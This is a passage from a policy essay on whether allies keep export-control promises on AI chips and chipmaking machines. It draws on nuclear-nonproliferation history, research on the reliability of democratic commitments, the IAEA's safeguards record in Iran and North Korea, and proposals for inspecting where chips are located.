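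The dependence argument also relies on the allies. China will need Nvidia's chips only as long as it can't make good ones itself, and it can't do that partly because the Netherlands and Japan withhold chipmaking machines. Selling chips while withholding machines is a coherent policy, since machines add more to China's long-run capacity. But it requires Dutch and Japanese companies to give up sales, which helps preserve a market for an American company.

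### Did the double standard change anyone's policy?

On 26 November 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, complained that Washington wanted stricter controls from its allies but still let China buy some advanced AI chips. "That doesn't add up," he said, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which cited the Dutch news agency ANP. Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips by then, but Washington had announced no change to its licensing policy.

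Americans have a similar complaint. ChinaTalk notes that only allied toolmakers can still service machines at advanced Chinese factories. The United States restricts equipment more tightly than its allies do, but it has made an exception to its restrictions on chips.

The H200 decision does not appear to have changed Dutch policy. There is no public sign that the Netherlands has loosened a control since December 2025 or refused something it had previously been willing to do. It has allowed ASML to service machines in China throughout, including the years when Washington blocked the H200. IO+'s *Government clashes with U.S. over strict ASML export rules* (2026) shows that the Dutch government already opposed the MATCH Act in May 2026. The H200 policy was five months old by then, but the double standard was not among the objections in that report. By November, Sjoerdsma was citing the double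 standard to defend the same position.

The Dutch have become more willing to resist the bill. Sjoerdsma said that if it passed, his government would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said on 30 November that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*. Both men objected to American law reaching European companies, and probably would have even if Nvidia had never sold China an H200. The double standard may still make it easier for a government to refuse Washington's next request, but that effect is very hard to detect in a government that was already refusing.

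### The nuclear exemption for India

In 2008 the United States persuaded the other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to make an exception to their export rules for India, a friendly country. The group had formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 1992 its members agreed not to sell reactors or fuel to any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers unless it accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. India had never joined the NPT and would not open its weapons facilities to inspectors.

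The Bush administration wanted India as a partner, partly to balance China, and in 2005 it promised to open civilian nuclear trade with India. India agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards and maintain its moratorium on nuclear tests. It did not have to join the NPT or stop producing material for weapons. The trade required an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to object, but they gave way under heavy American pressure, and the group approved the exemption on 6 September 2008.

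Other suppliers quickly used the exemption. France signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with India before the end of the month, and Russia agreed in December to build more reactors there. Kazakhstan, Canada and later Australia agreed to sell India uranium. Japan signed a nuclear agreement with India in 2016, its first with a country outside the NPT. None of these deals broke the rules, because the exemption applied to every member. But by 2025 American companies had not built any reactors in India under the exemption, largely because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident.

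China's sales to Pakistan, which is also outside the NPT, look more like defection. When China joined the group in 2004, it had already built one reactor at Chashma in Pakistan and agreed to build a second, and the other members accepted both as existing commitments. In October 2008, six weeks after the exemption for India, Pakistan's foreign minister announced that China would build two more. China said its earlier agreement with Pakistan covered them, while the United States said they needed their own exemption. China built them without one, followed by two much larger reactors near Karachi, and construction of a fifth reactor at Chashma began at the end of 2024. IAEA safeguards cover the reactors but not Pakistan's weapons facilities.

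The timing suggests that the exemption for India encouraged China, but there are other explanations. China had been supplying Pakistan since the 1990s, and both countries saw India as a rival. Suppliers had also stretched the rules before 2008, as when Russia sent fuel to an Indian power station in 2001 over the objections of nearly every other member. The exemption's main effect was probably to make it harder for Washington to punish China. American officials objected to the Pakistani reactors but imposed no penalty, which would have been awkward just after winning an exemption for India.

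Members otherwise kept to the rule. None followed China in selling reactors to Pakistan, and none sold one to Israel, which is also outside the NPT. In 2011 the group even tightened its conditions for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce material for bombs, and required buyers to belong to the NPT.

The other suppliers may have accepted the exemption partly because they could profit from it. France and Russia gained access to the Indian market on the same terms as the United States. The H200 policy benefits Nvidia, its American competitor AMD and the US Treasury, but it doesn't allow ASML to sell China any more machines. The Netherlands and Japan therefore have less reason to tolerate Washington's exception than France and Russia had in 2008.

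## Whether democratic institutions make governments keep their word

A government may also keep a promise because voters, a parliament or the courts would penalise it for breaking its word, even if its foreign partners did nothing. Democracies might therefore be expected to be reliable partners, but scholars long expected the opposite. *Democratic states and commitment in international relations* (Gaubatz, 1996) describes the older view that democracies struggle to commit themselves because public preferences change and leaders have to follow them. Researchers have since tested both views, mostly on military alliances, whose records go back two centuries.

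### What could bind a democratic government

Voters may dislike leaders who break their word. In a survey experiment, *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz asked Americans about a president who either stayed out of a foreign conflict or threatened to intervene and then backed down. The United States didn't fight in either version, but disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when the president had made the threat. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012 that a president loses less support by citing new information to justify backing down. Earlier research had found that abandoning an alliance treaty is also unpopular, and in *Reneging on alliances* (2023), Xu, Quek and Souva studied how far leaders can reduce that disapproval.

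Trade policy resembles export controls more than war does. In *Promises or Policies?* (2014), Stephen Chaudoin told Americans about a proposed trade barrier, and told only some of them that it would break an international agreement. The agreement mattered mainly to people without strong views on trade. Those who already favoured or opposed the barrier largely ignored the broken promise and judged the policy itself. This suggests that public disapproval would do less to protect agreements on chips, because the people who follow chip exports closely tend to have strong views already.

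Foreign governments can give voters a more practical reason to care whether their leader keeps agreements. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* (McGillivray and Smith, 2005) models partners who refuse to cooperate with a leader they have caught cheating until that leader leaves office. In the model, citizens can restore cooperation by removing the leader, and they do so if removal harms them less than losing the cooperation would. A prime minister is usually easier to remove than a dictator, so democratic leaders have more reason not to cheat.

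Legislatures can make a promise more durable by approving it. Lisa Martin argues in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that involving legislatures early reveals opposition before a government commits itself. In a 2019 comparison of American agreements, Julian Nyarko found that treaties, which need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, last longer than executive agreements, which a president can make without it. Part of the difference may arise because presidents choose to send the Senate the agreements that already have lasting support.

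Courts can enforce a promise if it is part of the law. In February 2024 a Dutch appeals court ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 fighter parts to Israel, citing a clear risk that Israel would use them in serious violations of humanitarian law. Human rights groups had brought the case under published treaty and EU rules. In October 2025 the Supreme Court returned the decision to the government but ordered it to reassess the export licence. Anyone asking a Dutch court to enforce the 2023 understanding on chipmaking machines would have no text to cite.

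A free press and an inquisitive parliament can expose a secret breach, though often too late to stop it. In 1985 the British government told Parliament that it would refuse new orders for defence equipment that would significantly help Iran or Iraq prolong their war. In December 1988, after the ceasefire, three junior ministers agreed on a looser policy and didn't announce it. British firms sold Iraq machine tools suited to making munitions. The policy change came out fully only after November 1992, when the trial of three directors of the toolmaker Matrix Churchill collapsed because a former minister's testimony undermined the prosecution. In 1996 a judge's inquiry found that ministers had given Parliament misleading answers. No minister resigned, and the government won the Commons vote on the inquiry's report by one.

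Democracies may also keep promises because they change policy slowly, especially where several parties or two chambers must agree. But governments can largely change export controls without such agreement. The Dutch government controls exports of chipmaking machines by ministerial regulation, and the US Commerce Department can license chip exports without Congress's approval. American export control law also exempts most of the department's decisions from ordinary judicial review.

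### Exporters, elections and promises without a treaty

Dai's *Why Comply?* (2005) explains why democratic accountability can also work against an agreement. In Dai's model, a government answers to two domestic groups, one that wants it to comply and one that doesn't. Each can withdraw its political support, but neither sees exactly what the government has done. Compliance rises with the votes the group in favour can swing and with how well it can monitor the government. Dai applies the model to a European agreement on acid rain, where environmental groups wanted governments to comply and polluting industries bore the cost.

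For chips and chipmaking machines, opponents of compliance have most of the information. ASML knows which licences it has applied for and how much each sale would earn. Far more people might be safer if China had fewer AI chips, but few of them vote on the issue and they rarely see licensing decisions. Dai's model therefore predicts steady pressure to under-implement the controls. The US House committee that obtained the toolmakers' sales records gave supporters of the controls some of the information they normally lack.

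Elections also shorten a leader's horizon. In the repeated game, an impatient government facing mild foreign punishment (T = 10, R = 6, P = 5, d = 0.7) would sell to the rival even if its partners were certain to notice. If a government that was caught also lost 10 points at home, once, in the year after the sale, a 43 percent chance of detection would deter it. If the public found out only four years after the sale, the required chance would rise to about 84 percent. A leader who expected to leave office before then would have even less to fear.

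A leader can more easily drop a predecessor's promise if the legislature never approved it. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, argue that democracies' informal commitments are especially doubtful because governments change and organised interests have influence. A formal alliance therefore improves a democracy's credibility more than a dictatorship's. By this argument, the unpublished understanding among the United States, the Netherlands and Japan is the kind of promise that democracies are worst at keeping.

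### The record on alliances and trade

Gaubatz found that alliances between democracies last longer than alliances between non-democracies or between a democracy and a non-democracy. In *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation* (1999), Brett Ashley Leeds examined records of dealings between states from 1953 to 1978 and likewise found that two democracies cooperated more readily than a democracy and an autocracy. But two autocracies also cooperated more readily than a mixed pair. The obstacle may therefore be the difference between regimes, which is discouraging for American agreements with the Gulf monarchies that buy chips.

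Neither finding shows whether democracies keep their promises, because an alliance can last for decades without anyone having to fight for it. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) looked at wars that triggered an alliance's obligations and checked whether members did what the text required. They did about 75 percent of the time, and democracies were less likely than other states to violate their commitments. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann 2018) extended the data to cover 1816 to 2003 and found a rate of 50 percent, with 66 percent before 1945 and 22 percent afterwards. Those figures include every type of government, so they don't show that democracies became less reliable, but the drop came while democracy was spreading.

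Gartzke and Gleditsch also found that, in war, democratic allies were less likely to intervene on a partner's side. Their result and Leeds's may both be right. An ally can stay out of a war without breaking its word if the treaty doesn't require it to fight, and democracies seem to write treaties that leave them this freedom. Among alliances signed between 1815 and 2003, those between democracies were more likely to require only consultation, and their defence pacts were more likely to limit when members had to help. If democracies promise less, that partly explains why they have a better record of compliance.

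Studies of how alliances end are more favorable to democracies. *Terminating Alliances* (Leeds and Savun 2007) examines bilateral alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. States tended to abandon an alliance when something changed its value, such as a shift in power or a new outside alliance. After accounting for such changes, democracies were less likely to leave in violation of the terms. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel 2009) tests the worry about elections directly, using every case between 1919 and 2001 in which a new leader drew support from different social groups than the previous leader had. These changes made non-democracies more likely to end a bilateral alliance early but had no effect in democracies.

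The most serious challenge to these results comes from Nieman and Gibler (2023), who argue in *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences* that peaceful surroundings help produce both democracy and reliable cooperation. Democracies cluster in places such as Western Europe where neighbours have settled their territorial disputes, so their allies seldom need to call on them. Once Nieman and Gibler account for how dangerous a state's surroundings are, democracies are no more reliable than other states. They cite France, which abandoned its fellow democracy Czechoslovakia in 1938. If they are right, a denial agreement is a harder test of a state's reliability than most alliances, because the temptation to sell arises every year and not only when war breaks out.

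Export controls resemble trade policy at least as much as they resemble alliances, and democracies seem to have less of an advantage in trade. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, find that when a new coalition takes power, democracies are steadier than non-democracies in their alliances, their votes at the United Nations and their use of sanctions. In trade, both types of government change course. A trade decision helps some industries and hurts others, so each new government has supporters to reward.

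In a working paper on disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO), Rosendorff and Smith (2015) reach a different result. They find that a change of leader greatly raises the risk of a dispute in an autocracy, but not in a democracy. The two findings are compatible if new democratic leaders change trade policy within the rules. However, WTO disputes are a rough measure of rule-breaking, since partners don't challenge every violation.

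### Nuclear weapons and dual-use exports

The nuclear record suggests that the type of dictatorship matters more than whether a country is a democracy. Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks argue in *Making It Personal* (2014) that earlier studies found regime type had little effect because they lumped all dictatorships together. Personalist dictators, who face no party or army strong enough to check them, were substantially more likely than other leaders to pursue nuclear weapons. Such dictators want the bomb to protect themselves from foreign attempts to remove them, and few people at home can object to the cost.

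Iraq under Saddam Hussein and Libya under Muammar Gaddafi sought nuclear weapons even though both had joined the NPT. The IAEA's board has found six states in breach of their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. None was a democracy when the violations took place. The closest democratic case is South Korea, which admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. The board expressed concern but did not formally find a breach. The experiments were small, but South Korea's good relations with the board's leading members probably helped too.

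The evidence on regime type is thinner for exports. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Exporting Mass Destruction?* (2008) analyses American sales of dual-use goods in the decade after the Cold War. Both political relations and commerce shaped who received them, and democracies tended to get more. But the study covers only American exports, so it can't show whether democracies control their exports better than dictatorships do. West Germany's exports to Iraq and its deal with Brazil suggest that democracy doesn't guarantee good export control.

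### The American exit from the Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. It would remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges, keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, and enrich to no more than 3.67 percent, far below weapons grade. On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the agreement and would restore its sanctions.

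Iran had not given Washington an obvious excuse to withdraw. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, apart from two small, brief excesses of heavy water in 2016. The day after Trump's announcement, the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, said again that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments. Trump objected mainly to the deal's terms, because important limits would expire and missiles weren't covered. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them.

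When Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, most of the mechanisms that are supposed to restrain a democracy were present. The terms were public, inspectors had reported on compliance, and the press covered the decision closely. In a CNN poll taken days before the announcement, 63 percent of Americans opposed withdrawal. But Trump had campaigned against the deal in 2016, so to his supporters he was keeping a promise. Theories that voters punish leaders for breaking promises usually assume that the leader made the promise himself, or at least that voters hold him responsible for it.

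Barack Obama didn't submit the Iran nuclear deal to the Senate for ratification as a treaty, and his State Department described it as a set of political commitments that nobody had signed. A majority in each chamber opposed the deal, but opponents in the Senate had only 58 votes, two short of the number needed to end debate. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen", so Iran knew the risk when it agreed.

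The Iran deal might not have held even if it had been a treaty. The Senate approved the missile defence treaty by 88 votes to 2 in 1972, yet President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 without asking the Senate. That treaty did require him to give six months' notice, whereas the Iran deal had no withdrawal clause.

In the talks that began in 2021, Iran asked for a guarantee that a later American president wouldn't leave the nuclear deal again. Joe Biden could not give one, and the talks failed. If Iran had blamed only Trump, as in McGillivray and Smith's model, Biden's election should have repaired the damage. Iran had apparently concluded that the problem was the American political system, or at least found that a useful argument.

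Britain, France and Germany stayed in the deal after the United States withdrew, although most of their large companies left Iran for fear of American sanctions. Four democracies had made the same promise and only one withdrew, so being a democracy can't explain the difference.

### Why the democratic suppliers behave differently

The same difficulty arises with AI because the countries that supply the most important chips, machines and components are all democracies. They are the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Germany. Regime type therefore can't explain why American engineers stopped servicing advanced Chinese factories while Dutch and Japanese engineers continued. Comparing the suppliers with the non-democracies that import chips wouldn't help, because the importers made a different promise. Testing the theory would require an autocracy that made advanced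 lithography machines and had promised not to sell them to China.

Institutions within each democracy differ. In the United States, Congress has generally wanted stricter controls than the president. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of the annual defence bill, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling to China and other countries under arms embargoes. Nvidia lobbied against the act, and Congress left it out of the final law that December, the month Trump announced he would allow H200 sales. In January 2026 a House committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block individual chip sales much as it can block arms sales. That power may be weak in practice, since Congress has never stopped an arms sale by passing a resolution of disapproval over a president's objection.

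The pressure on the executive comes from a few companies with a great deal to gain. Trump reversed course on Nvidia's H20 chip within three months in 2025, so electoral turnover can't explain the change. Nvidia's chief executive met Trump days before the company announced that sales would resume. The meeting doesn't prove that lobbying caused the decision, because Washington was also negotiating with Beijing over rare earths at the time. Dutch ministers have to weigh their promises to Washington against the interests of ASML. In 2024 they promised 2.5 billion euros for the company's home region to keep it in the country.

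Dutch elections have changed export policy less than the older view of democracies would predict. Every cabinet since 2019 has kept EUV machines out of China. The trade minister who extended the controls in 2024 and 2025 belonged to Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom, which had never held a cabinet post before. This fits the finding by Leeds and colleagues that new coalitions in democracies don't usually abandon old commitments. But American pressure continued throughout, so we can't tell from the Dutch case whether institutional stability or American dominance kept the policy in place. Japan is an even weaker test, because the Liberal Democratic Party has led every government since the controls began.

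The change of administration in Washington in 2025 had a more mixed result. The new administration kept the controls on chipmaking machines but dropped the AI Diffusion Framework before companies had to comply with it. The machine controls had been in force for two years, so officials were already administering them and companies had adapted. Only the officials who wrote the framework were invested in it, and they had just left office.

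### The argument that China would cheat

Some opponents of AI treaties think a state's type of government determines whether it would comply. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China accepts the benefits of agreements but uses its power to stop others from enforcing them. In their view, courts and laws make the United States and its allies comply, so a treaty would slow them down while China secretly continued. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, write that such agreements "will never bind illiberal nations".

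Parts of China's record support the view that governments without democratic institutions are less likely to keep their word. In the trade deal of January 2020, China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American exports over two years. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calculated that it bought 58 percent of the total it had committed to, and none of the extra $200 billion. The pandemic and the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX explain part of the shortfall. The United States never used the deal's penalties. In its 1984 declaration with Britain, China also promised to preserve Hong Kong's freedoms for fifty years after the handover. Britain considers the 2020 national security law and later changes to Hong Kong's elections to be breaches, which China denies.

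China's record at the WTO is better. James Bacchus, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu concluded in a 2018 study for the Cato Institute that China had opened its market at least somewhat in response to nearly every completed complaint against it. After losing a case over rare earths in 2014, China ended its export quotas and duties the following year. It can also comply slowly and narrowly. The WTO ruled against its restrictions on foreign payment card companies in 2012, but no American company got a licence to process payments in the local currency until American Express did in 2020. When China restricted rare earths again in 2025, it used export licences and cited national security.

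Democracies do this too. The United States lost a WTO case over cotton subsidies in 2005, paid Brazil to hold off retaliating, and settled only in 2014. A fair comparison would match cases by how much each government stood to lose by complying, and these examples are not matched that way. They do suggest that China complies more when a tribunal can authorise retaliation than when a partner has to decide alone whether to punish it.

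Dodge and Hochberg support their general claim about China with a single example, the decline of the American telecoms company Lucent. Their comparison with the Soviet Union fits well, because the Soviets joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then built an enormous secret programme. Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty are a poor comparison, because they began under the democratic Weimar Republic. The German army trained pilots and tested weapons in the Soviet Union in the 1920s. The Manchester Guardian exposed part of this cooperation in December 1926. A Social Democrat denounced it in parliament and the government fell within days, but the secret training continued until 1933.

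McBride and Thierer cite China's refusal to sign a non-binding blueprint on military AI in 2024. Refusing is different from cheating, since a government that planned to ignore its promises would have had little reason not to sign. The United States declined to sign the next version in February 2026.

An agreement to deny China chips requires nothing of China, so it could work even if China would cheat on an agreement to limit its own AI. Dodge and Hochberg accept this and favour strict export controls. But the controls depend on governments that Dodge and Hochberg expect to obey the law, and they still call for "focused pressure on U.S. allies". They could reply that the rule of law binds allies only to commitments they have made, and that the Dutch and Japanese never agreed to everything Washington wants.

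## What an international organisation can detect and punish

An international organisation can check on any member, including a dictatorship without courts or voters to hold it to its word. In the repeated game, it can raise p, the chance that partners detect cheating, and lower P by organising a punishment. The IAEA, the usual model for an AI agency, has its own staff to detect cheating, but enforcement is left to the member states and the UN Security Council, as NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* explains.

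### From declaration to referral

Nearly every NPT member without nuclear weapons has a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The state declares all its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it, then reports whenever material arrives, leaves or changes form.

The agency checks these reports by material accounting. For each plant, it takes the amount present at the start of a period, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with what is there at the end. The difference, called "material unaccounted for", is rarely zero, because some material sticks to the pipes and no measurement is exact.

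Inspectors visit to test the figures. They count and weigh containers, take samples, check the agency's seals, review footage from its cameras and compare the plant with its declared design. Each year the agency's staff consider these results alongside satellite images, trade records and tips from other governments, and draw a conclusion about each state.

If a state can't or won't explain a discrepancy, the director general reports it to the Board of Governors, whose 35 member governments decide whether the state is in non-compliance. The board can cut off the agency's technical help and recommend that the General Conference, where every member state has a vote, suspend the state's membership rights. Under the agency's statute, the board "shall report" non-compliance to the Security Council, but ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out that the board has a lot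 of discretion over what counts as reportable and how long to wait. The Council can then impose binding sanctions if nine of its fifteen members agree and no permanent member vetoes them.

### How much material, and how soon

IAEA inspectors aim to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reproduces the definition, which allows for material lost during manufacture. The agency also sets a target for how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion.

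| Material | Significant quantity | Detection target |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Either of these in used reactor fuel | As above | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The targets roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts if it had secretly prepared everything else, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The agency estimates that time at 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, so a monthly check could come too late.

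It is also hard to measure the material in large plants accurately enough to detect theft. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. An error of 1 percent in the yearly balance would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore rely heavily on cameras and seals at such plants, and they can't treat every shortfall as theft. The Washington think tank FDD (2017) notes that even missing an inspection target isn't evidence of diversion.

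The IAEA does all this with modest resources. It reported more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024, an average of slightly more than two per site. It has a few hundred inspectors and a regular safeguards budget of roughly 150 million euros a year, less than the price of one new EUV machine.

### Who caught the cheats

In most of the six cases where the board has found a state in breach of its safeguards agreement, somebody else exposed the breach first.

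| State and year of finding | What first exposed the breach | What the Security Council did |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Inspections imposed after the Gulf War | Had already ordered it to disarm, under sanctions |
| Romania, 1992 | Its own new government | Nothing, as the breach was over |
| North Korea, 1993 | The agency's laboratory analysis | Urged it to comply |
| Libya, 2004 | Its own admission, after talks with the United States and Britain | Welcomed its decision to disarm |
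| Iran, 2005 | An exile opposition group | Imposed sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria, 2011 | Israel's bombing of a suspected reactor | Nothing |

This list can't give a detection rate. It leaves out states that cheated without getting caught, and states that never tried because they expected inspectors to catch them.

Inspectors failed to detect Iraq's nuclear weapons work before 1991. They visited the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and found the declared material where it was supposed to be. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings on the same site, which inspectors had no routine right to enter. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash programme to make a bomb from the declared uranium itself. Inspectors checked that uranium in November 1990 and it was all there. Iraq planned to extract what it needed before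 they came back, but the war interrupted the work.

Because of the Iraqi programme, the agency's members agreed to give inspectors more powers. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, under which a state also declares activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. The protocol is voluntary, and 144 states had one in force by mid-2025 (IAEA, 2025). Even with a protocol, the agency needs years to conclude that a state has no undeclared material. For 2025, it reached that conclusion about 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had the protocol, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

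The North Korean case, by contrast, was a failure to punish. In 1992 North Korea told the agency it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples from the plant and its waste. Chemical separation removes americium from plutonium, and more slowly builds up as the plutonium ages, so the amount present shows when the separation took place. The samples pointed to at least three separations over several years. American satellite images also showed two places where North Korea seemed to have hidden waste.

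The International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two sites in North Korea in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board found the country in non-compliance on 1 April, less than a year after North Korea's false declaration. The Security Council, where China could veto sanctions, only urged North Korea to comply. A deal with the United States froze the known plutonium programme from 1994 until 2002, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Better inspectors would have made little difference, because the cheating had already been detected.

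### Iran from 2002 to 2026

In August 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Building it secretly may not have been a breach, because the rules that applied to Iran at the time normally required it to provide design information only 180 days before a plant received nuclear material. But inspectors then learned that Iran had imported uranium in 1991 and experimented with it for years without declaring it.

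The agency had documented most of this by November 2003. The board waited until September 2005 to find Iran in non-compliance and until February 2006 to report it to the Security Council, partly because Britain, France and Germany were trying to negotiate a halt to enrichment. The Council imposed sanctions in December 2006 and three more rounds by 2010, with Russia and China voting in favour each time. Iran kept enriching uranium despite the sanctions, and accepted limits only in the deals of 2013 and 2015.

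Iran also cut back what inspectors could see. It applied the Additional Protocol provisionally from December 2003 but stopped in February 2006, the same month the board reported Iran. It resumed under the 2015 deal and stopped again in February 2021, after the United States had left the deal.

The second finding of non-compliance came on 12 June 2025, when the IAEA's board found that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several sites (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Israel must have prepared its attack well before the vote, so the timing doesn't show that the finding caused it.

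The attack reduced the agency's knowledge more than Iran's earlier obstruction had. Just before the attack, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. If the whole stock was enriched to 60 percent, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and nobody outside Iran has verified the stock since. The agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, according to the Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

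In September 2025 the agency and Iran agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. The old UN sanctions returned later that month, through a clause that Iran had accepted in 2015. Any party to the nuclear deal could restore them unless the Security Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Because the vote was on keeping them lifted, Russia and China couldn't use their vetoes to stop Britain, France and Germany from bringing them back. Russia and China refuse to recognise the result. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution against it.

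The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June, after Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum on ending the war, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Inspectors went to the Bushehr nuclear power station that month and again in September, but Iran has kept them out of the bombed sites. The inspectors also don't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they were due to visit on the day Israel first attacked.

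On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report the 2025 finding on Iran to the Security Council, after putting it off three times. Russia and China voted against. They would probably veto new sanctions, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The agency followed the same procedure in 2006, but Russia and China, two of the Council's five permanent members, no longer want to punish Iran.

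In November Iran told the agency that it couldn't discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). They said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency couldn't demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). But Grossi had said repeatedly that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, though he hadn't condemned the attackers by name.

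Thirteen of Iran's 22 declared facilities escaped the 2025 attacks, but in the months before the International Atomic Energy Agency's June 2026 report, inspectors got into only one of them, Bushehr. Danger at the bombed sites therefore doesn't fully explain Iran's refusal to admit inspectors. The agency can't tell whether Iran is hiding something or holding back access as its best remaining bargaining chip. Inspectors should check highly enriched uranium every month, but they had not checked Iran's for more than 17 months.

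### What inspectors could count for AI

No international body inspects compliance with the agreements on chips and chipmaking machines. The Wassenaar Arrangement leaves inspection and punishment to its members. CoCom had the same weakness. In December 1985 an employee of the trading company involved in the Toshiba sale reported it to CoCom. CoCom had no investigators to send, so it passed the allegation to the Japanese government, which questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial.

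Lithography machines would be the easiest thing to count. ASML sells only a few hundred a year, and the most advanced are the size of a bus and need regular servicing by the company's engineers. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary raised the fear that one of these advanced machines had reached China. Inspectors with ASML's serial numbers could have checked by visiting every factory that was supposed to have one.

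Inspectors for a denial agreement would not need to enter China to check whether machines had been diverted there. They could start from the makers' sales records and confirm that each machine is still where its owner says it is, outside China. Nuclear inspectors have a harder job, because a state may have produced material they have never heard of. Checking sales records works only while China can't make equivalent machines itself, and it doesn't account for machines already there.

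Chips are smaller and far more numerous, but inspectors could check a random sample. If a fraction f of the chips listed at a site is missing and an inspector checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one missing is about 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With 1 percent missing, a sample of 300 gives a 95 percent chance. The inspector needs a reliable list of the chips that should be there and a way to recognise fakes. Owners will also sometimes claim that missing chips broke and were scrapped.

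*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how two rival powers could check each other's computing power. Inspectors could start immediately by counting chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to check that the chips stay there. Later, each chip could answer signals from servers at known places, and the delay would limit how far away it could be. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. But each chip would need a secret digital key to prove its identity, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

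Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres. Hidden data centres may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites. Chip production is much more concentrated, so an agency could record most AI chips at TSMC before they are sold. It would still have to find the chips sold before monitoring began.

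#### Checking what the chips are doing

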